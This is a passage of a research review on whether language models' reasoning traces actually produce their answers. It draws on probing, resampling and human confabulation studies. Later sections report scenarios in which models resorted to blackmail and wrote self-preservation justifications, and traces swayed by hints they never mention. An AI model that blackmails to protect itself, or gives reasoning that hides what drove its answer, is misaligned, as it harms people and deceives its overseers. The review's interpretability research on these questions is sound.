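Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after its answer last changed. Datta and colleagues regard most of this text as redundant because stopping early reduced accuracy only slightly. But the evidence doesn't fully support the word "explain" in their title, because the model may be using some of that text to check its answer. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it may still be worth doing because it could find one on another run.

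Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers and probes with what a reader could learn from the trace. The reader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw the trace so far and either named the answer it pointed to or replied that the answer was not yet clear. The researchers measured how fast each method's accuracy rose as the trace went on, then compared the rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's rate and the reader's rate differed by 0.417 on recall questions and by 0.012 on hard science questions.

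These figures compare how fast the reader's and the probe's accuracy rise over a trace. If the reader's accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while the probe's rises from 80% to 95%, the slopes are far apart because the probe could already decode most of what the reader later learns from the text. If both rise together, the answer becomes readable from the text and the activations at about the same pace. This was nearly the case for DeepSeek-R1 on the science questions, but less so for GPT-OSS 120B, where the slopes differed by 0.227 on those questions and 0.435 on recall. The result therefore depends on the model as well as the difficulty.

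One recall question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe also reached 90% confidence, but in an answer that is right only for an older version of the language. At step 38 the model considered the difference between versions, and both the trace and the probe switched to another option, so a real change of answer can follow even a very confident probe reading.

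Signs of second thoughts in a trace partly reflected real uncertainty. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on recall questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step when the probe's confidence had been below 90% at some point. But they did not reliably occur when the probe's reading shifted, so a reader can't use them to locate the shift.

On problems that need several steps, models often seem to settle on an answer suddenly. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They stopped each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and measured the model's confidence in it. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on one set of maths problems, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the point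 of the largest rise the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B usually reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

Before that point, the model was briefly confident in other answers in some traces. Separate runs on the same maths problem tended to pass through the same wrong answers, which suggests that the models were working through the problem rather than changing answers at random.

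Scalena and colleagues also corrupted some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is a little uneven, because in the second case the model could still read the intact derivation. When they corrupted half the later numbers, 28% of answers changed, so the text after the boundary can still affect the answer if enough of it is corrupted.

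These results can't show how often models settle their answers before reasoning. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace on a problem the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed most of the cases where it could have settled its answer first.

### The answer or the next word?

When a model weighs several options in its chain of thought, it has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe meant to detect the model's decision might only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by looking at points where the next word and the decision differ.

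Researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. In the traces that ended correctly, they found the first place where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At that point, one probe predicted the candidate that came next with 96.6% accuracy, against 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. Another probe predicted the final answer with only 22.1% accuracy, against 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with probe accuracy rising from 39% four tokens before to 86% one token before.

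The activations may still have contained information about the final answer. To check how sensitive their method was, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%. The probe could have missed a weaker signal or one in a different form.

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. With Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, they used the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues and looked at points where the next option the model mentioned was not its final answer. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the probe for the next option. The probe could detect the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer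 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. The model, the questions, the kind of probe and the points examined all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference reversed the result.

Their objection matters most for probes in the middle of a trace. Cox and colleagues probed the model before the first word of its reasoning, as did Esakkiraja and colleagues in their earliest readings. The model normally isn't about to state its answer at that point, so it is harder to explain these readings as detecting the next word. They may still reflect a feature of the question that only correlates with the answer.

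### A decision that forms late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that a model's decision could be predicted accurately from its activations only near the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and decided whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. Before the model began reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added almost no information about the decision. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, and most of the rise came near the end.

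A probe can detect this kind of decision early if the model has already made it. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe could read the decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997. The reading from late in the reasoning is less informative, because by then the model may have written that the assistant should stay silent, and the probe could be detecting that sentence.

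They therefore also changed the traces. Cutting a trace short altered many decisions, and putting meaningless filler in its place altered even more. These changes alone don't show that the missing reasoning mattered, because this model tends to speak up almost every time without normal reasoning, so any disruption pushes it that way. But keeping the first half of the real trace brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did. The content of the reasoning therefore did affect the decision, though Mendi and Bent describe the effect as modest.

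### Recall, multi-step problems and judgments

For recall questions, models often have an answer before they reason. Both probes and forced answers show this, at least for large models such as DeepSeek-R1. Smaller models based on R1 showed less of the answer at the start, probably because they had less of the relevant knowledge. Readers can learn little from a trace on such a question about where the answer came from, but the model may still follow a trace that goes wrong, as happened with the misleading traces about anachronisms.

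For problems with several steps, the trace usually produces the answer. Probes early in the trace predict the final answer poorly, the answers models give when forced to stop early often change as the trace continues, and corrupting numbers in the trace lowers accuracy. The later part of a trace may still add little, because models often keep writing long after they have the answer.

Judgments varied in how readable they were before the reasoning was written. Answers about whether a behaviour is socially acceptable were as readable in advance as answers to factual questions, and deleting the reasoning trace changed at most 2% of them. Answers about whether to speak up in a conversation were hardly readable in advance. Familiarity may explain the difference, since models have seen many judgments about telling tales or keeping things clean, while each conversation was new.

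Even a model's everyday recommendations can be hard to change. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs under every version of the prompt, with or without reasoning. A separate model, trained to answer questions about activations, gave "walk" in 15 of 22 runs just before the recommendation, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. However, it also gave "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. If the readings reflected only the model's decision, they should have been "drive" in those runs, so they may partly reflect the topic.

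The method was sensitive to how Jo worded the question. In a check on text that already contained the recommendation to walk, the second model found it in only 2 of 16 runs when asked what answer was coming, but in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive". The method may therefore fail to find an early answer even when the model has one.

Reasoning can also change what a model chooses to do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two models whose actions departed from their own moral judgments. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to those judgments than a non-moral task of the same length did. This suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. But these models had a separate judgment to return to, which isn't true of every choice.

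Hardly any of these experiments concern preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) is an exception. It steered a Gemma model as it chose between two tasks. Steering along a "preference" direction moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to 0.99, while a random direction had no effect. A direction in the activations can therefore control such a choice, but the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning trace would have changed it.

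Buchanan and Foster had four small models choose between portfolios, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not remove the models' bias towards options in a particular position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63, where zero means no bias, and in Qwen3 8B it changed direction. The models may have settled on an option because of its position and then justified it, or an early remark about one option may have influenced the rest of the reasoning. Comparing only the answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

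Probing for preferences before the trace also can't distinguish between runs on the same question, because the model has read the same text and so starts each run with the same activations. If it answers "replace" to the school bus question in half its runs and "keep" in the other half, no probe before the trace can predict a single run better than a coin toss. The high AUCs in these studies come from comparing different questions, most of which the model presumably answers the same way in most runs. They show that a model's initial preference varies between questions, but not what happens when that preference is weak.

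For the bus question, an experimenter would need to run the model many times and probe every trace after each sentence. If the runs that end in "keep" can be told apart from those that end in "replace" only after the model has written about the budget or safety, the experimenter would swap those sentences between runs. If the answers change with the sentences, the model was forming its answer as it wrote.

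## Where does the comparison with people break down?

A model that answers the school bus question a hundred times starts every run from the same state, whereas a person answering it a second time remembers the first. The human research is still relevant, but each difference like this rules out a particular inference from people to models.

### A secret choice that the model never made

If you ask a friend to secretly think of a number, she will normally have one in mind before you ask what it is. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether the same is true of two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and then asked which it had chosen.

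The models spread their answers across the ten options, even though every run had reached the question with identical text. A model's state depends only on its parameters and the text so far, so if one run ends in "3" and another in "7", the difference must have arisen after the question, when the sampling step picked a token. Neither number can have been a choice the model made earlier in that run without writing it down. The word "DONE" isn't evidence of a choice either, because Shkolnikov's program wrote it into the transcript, and a model following the instruction would have written it whether or not it had chosen anything.

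In a second version, the prompt added that the model's secret choice was option 8, and the models then gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability. In a third, Shkolnikov let sampling pick an option and left it in the transcript, and the models' later preference followed it about 99% of the time. When asked to explain their choice, the models justified whichever option the text contained.

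These models can therefore keep to a choice by reading it once it is in the text. The experiment shows that we can't infer an earlier decision from a model's later report. Shkolnikov writes that Luo and colleagues asked a model about its secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as drift in a hidden belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when there was no earlier choice, and almost none when the text stated one.

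*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a model playing the answerer in 20 questions never settles on an object, and that each reply only narrows the range of objects it could still name. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a proof. Suppose a model is hosting Hangman, the last two letters are "at", and both "cat" and "hat" fit everything in the conversation. The player guesses "c". The host should say yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "hat". But a model that sees only the conversation has the same probability of saying yes in either case, so it can't reliably be right in both.

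The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A model whose state always favoured "cat" at this point could play consistently without having chosen the word in this game. To see what models do in practice, Baldelli and colleagues played 50 games with each of four models and split each conversation into branches after four turns. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, trying five words that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. In a similar test, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness.

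| Model | Hangman: private reasoning deleted → kept | Patient: private reasoning deleted → kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% → 94% | 2% → 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% → 82% | 26% → 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% → 94% | 12% → 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% → 98% | 14% → 82% |

GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several different words in the same game of Hangman when its reasoning was deleted after each turn. All four models usually passed when the reasoning was kept. So a reasoning model can make a secret choice, but it does so in text the user doesn't see. Baldelli and colleagues found in late 2025 that standard chat interfaces still discarded that text between turns.

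### What a state can hold without any text

Two runs with the same text have the same state, but that state can already favor one option. After "DONE", a model might give option 7 a probability of 0.6, and a probe might detect this. A model that is 95% likely to answer "replace" before it writes anything has a stored answer to the bus question and lacks only a decision that could differ from one run to the next.

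A model's internal state can also hold information that its text doesn't show. Researchers have trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found signals related to the word "gold" in the activations of a model that was keeping it secret. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the secret word appeared in 3 of 384 transcripts of such models. Yet for one model, the word appeared in a tool's written descriptions of the activations at 21% of positions in the user's message, before the model had written any hint.

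These words came from training, so they were the same in every run. They show that a model can hold an unstated fact, but not that it can pick one during a run. *ParaScopes* (2025) reports that activations at a paragraph break contain information about what the model will write next, mostly in layers 60% to 80% of the way through the network. This information varies with the preceding text, but it is identical in two runs that reach the break with the same text. A probe of these activations can therefore provide evidence of an earlier inclination or plan, which the model's later account of itself can't provide alone.

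### Reasons that come before the answer

The shoppers in the stockings study explained their choice after they had made it, so their explanation can't have caused it. A model produces its reasoning trace before the answer and reads it at every later step. So the finding that people often invent reasons after choosing doesn't show that a trace didn't affect the answer. The poster study is a closer human counterpart, because people gave their reasons before choosing.

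A trace can even carry an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a small reasoning model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked one trace that had reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted longer and longer portions of it into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish 100 times from each point. Longer portions led to the wrong answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also made the model use the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less often.

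Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". But they used only traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the opening of such a trace would probably favour that answer even if the model had written the trace without a hint. To measure what the hint added, they would also need traces that reached the same wrong answer without it.

A sentence that comes before the answer can cause it, but doesn't necessarily do so. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "decorative" if it has minimal causal effect on the model's answer, which the researchers test by slightly changing numbers in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues found something similar in scenarios where models could resort to blackmail. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences hardly affected what the models did, whereas sentences in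 which they formed a plan had more effect. Someone reading these traces would probably name self-preservation as the motive, much as readers of the story about the drowned baby credited the passage about her crib. So a trace can contain the kind of mistaken reason that people give, but we have to test a sentence to find out whether it is one.

### Rereading instead of remembering

A model can reread its choice, whereas a person has to remember it, so a model's success at spotting a swapped choice is weak evidence of what it knows about its own preferences. For the same reason, explanations that depend on forgetting, such as query theory, can't apply to models.

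But a model can reread only what the software keeps. Suppose it writes a page of reasoning about the buses and recommends replacing them, and the user asks why in the next message. If the interface has deleted the reasoning, the model sees only the recommendation and has to work out what would plausibly have led to it, which is what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. The comparison with people therefore fits this later explanation better than the original trace, and how well it fits depends on whether the interface keeps the reasoning.

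False feedback still affected people's political opinions a week later. Nothing a model writes in a conversation changes its parameters, so no such effect carries over into a new conversation. A change of answer within one conversation is therefore not evidence of a lasting change of attitude. Some software saves notes and pastes them into later conversations, but any effect then comes from the model rereading those notes.

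Further training can produce a lasting change. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. The researchers then tested the models on other matters, including how they would cope with a situation and what they would notice in it. Averaged over the six beliefs, models chose replies that fitted the trained belief on 31% to 41% of items, up from 16.7%. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained to sound incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to sound capable.

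The effect was larger when the reactions appeared as the model's own replies (a shift of 22.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B) than when they appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam (16.5 points). This resembles Gemma's bias towards an answer labelled as its own, but Wu and colleagues note that the two versions also differed in format. The mechanism also differs from self-perception. Bem's participants drew a conclusion from what they had done, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters to make certain text more likely, and the wider change is a by-product. A model's past statements might still shape its later opinions if a developer trained it on its own conversations, but only because the developer chose to use them.

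### Rewards for reaching the right answer

Reinforcement learning rewards traces that lead to correct answers, whereas nobody rewarded the students in the jam study for giving reasons that led them to the experts' favourite. On problems where a model needs the steps, this reward should favour traces whose steps help produce the answer. A person explaining a choice she has already made faces no similar pressure to give reasons that helped her make it.

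Suppose a model can recall the answer to a maths problem without working it out. It earns the same reward whether it writes "I've seen this one before" and gives the answer or makes up a derivation. We therefore can't use human experiments to estimate how often models confabulate, because training pressure on reasoning traces could make the rate higher or lower than in people.

The effect of this training on reasoning about preferences is less clear. A program can't verify whether the town should replace its buses, so the model's approach to that question may be a habit carried over from maths problems or a style that human raters liked. A model that reasons carefully towards a correct integral may be doing something quite different when it writes an equally careful page about buses.

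### Chance variation and indecision

When a person gives different answers to the same question, we might reasonably suspect that she is undecided. A model can give different answers because of the sampling step alone. Suppose that, when it answers the bus question directly, its score for "replace" is 2.2 higher than its score for "keep". Using the formula for the odds of two options, and dividing the gap by the temperature *T*, we get

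$$\frac{P(\text{replace})}{P(\text{keep})} = e^{2.2/T}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model answers "keep" about 10% of the time, so two runs will disagree about 18% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it answers "keep" only about 1% of the time, and at 2, about 25%. The model's state before the answer is the same in all three cases, so how undecided it looks depends partly on the temperature the developer chose.

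Shkolnikov shows how this can mislead. In the experiment, models answered yes/no questions about an equipment log they were given. Some sampling settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. The settings used here left the wrong answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases about one in five sampled answers was wrong, and wrong answers occurred even when the model's scores favoured the right one. An observer who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model believed something false or was lying.

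A chance event in a reasoning trace can have a larger effect because it comes earlier. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a model asked who the British head of state is. If the model happens to write that the current year is 2021 rather than 2024, it will name a different person, even though it isn't undecided between the two.

Indecision roughly corresponds to a model's probabilities being close to even. But to tell an even split from an unlucky sample, researchers have to estimate those probabilities from many runs or read them from the model's scores. Kumaran and colleagues did this by including a condition that gave the model no advice and hid its first answer, so any change of answer there came from sampling or from the small change in the prompt.

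### Human patterns learned from human text

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they can reproduce a human pattern without whatever causes it in people. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. People hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together. GPT-3 judged the similarity of notes in the same way, and GPT-4's judgments of colours reproduced the colour wheel. These judgments can't have come from hearing the notes or seeing the colours.

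Similar behaviour in people and models does not establish a similar mechanism, a point at issue in the dispute over cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o. The risk of wrongly inferring one is greatest for experiments with well-known results.

Learning to predict text also affects models in ways that have no obvious human counterpart. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A person might miscount too, but probably not because the correct number is less common in writing. If a model's stated preference is also a common phrase, researchers should check whether its answer changes when the same option is worded less familiarly.

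### Running the same moment twice

Some of these differences make models easier to study than people. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave their students about an hour of other work between choosing bets and pricing them. An experimenter can ask a model to choose, return it to its earlier state, and ask it to price the same bet with no memory of having chosen. Shkolnikov restored a saved state before each question so that no question could influence the next. Kumaran and colleagues read the model's confidence from its scores instead of asking about it, which could have changed its next answer.

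The poster study had to compare women who gave reasons with other women who didn't. With a model, an experimenter can change a single sentence and keep everything before it identical. Macar and colleagues measured the effect of a sentence in a hiring decision as the change in the probability of an interview once the model had written it:

$$\text{effect of } s_i = P(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - P(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

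Suppose a model finishes its bus trace 100 times from just before a sentence about parents' unease and answers "replace" in 45 runs. It then finishes the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and answers "replace" in 60. The sentence's estimated effect is 15 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points, so even this fairly large effect would be barely detectable. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a similar method to measure how one sentence changes the chance that a particular later sentence appears, which can show how an early remark affects the rest of a trace.

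If researchers delete a sentence, the model may make the same point again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation took between one and four attempts, fewer than any other kind. Inserted sentences don't always affect the text around them. In the blackmail scenarios, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no effect, compared with 11.4% of sentences that the model had generated at that point.

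The experimenter also has to check whether the trace already contains the answer. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, about 87% of traces stated the eventual answer before the point where Shkolnikov measured the model's preference. A measurement there partly tests whether the model's preference matches an answer it has already written, so Shkolnikov cut each trace before the first sentence that committed to an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* used a related control, removing only the final statement of the answer from worked maths solutions and leaving the steps intact.

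These methods give much better evidence about causes than a psychologist can get from one person. They give weaker evidence about models in general, because a thousand reruns of Qwen3-8B still test only one model, like a thousand measurements of one student.

### Can a shared function justify the comparison?

Someone might reply that mechanisms don't matter if people and models face the same problem. Ku and colleagues defend this kind of comparison using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The laws of aerodynamics help explain how birds fly even though species flap and soar differently. In the same way, putting reasons into words might distort judgment in any system that relies on those words.

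Liu and colleagues tested a version of this reply with their six tasks. Their rule was that reasoning harms models only where the human limitation also applies to the model. The rule predicted where reasoning would do harm more accurately than where it wouldn't.

Their results also partly address the worry about human text. The letter strings followed 100 randomly generated sets of rules, so the models can't have learned their mistakes from text about people who made the same ones. That explanation is harder to rule out for Wu and colleagues, who used a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy to predict how a trained belief would spread. The theory predicted this well, but models are trained on a great deal of text about how people with low opinions of themselves talk and behave. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their results can't distinguish this theory from others that divide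 beliefs about the self in the same way.

The reply works best for constructed preferences. A person and a model both have to reach a single answer from many considerations, and the ones they write down can influence that answer too much. This effect doesn't depend on a secret choice or lasting memory, and an experimenter can account for random variation in sampling by running the model many times. The reply is weaker for self-perception. A model can use its earlier words as evidence of its view, but it keeps no resulting attitude after the conversation ends.

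The comparison with people is weakest for choice blindness, because a model that can reread its choice, or no longer has access to it, isn't doing the task that people fail at.

Reinforcement learning is also a problem for the reply, because it changes the purpose of the text. When people explain a choice to an experimenter, they are trying to make it understandable to someone else, whereas training has shaped a model's trace on a maths problem to reach the right answer. A comparison based on function should therefore treat a trace about long multiplication differently from one about school buses, even when the same model wrote both in the same style.
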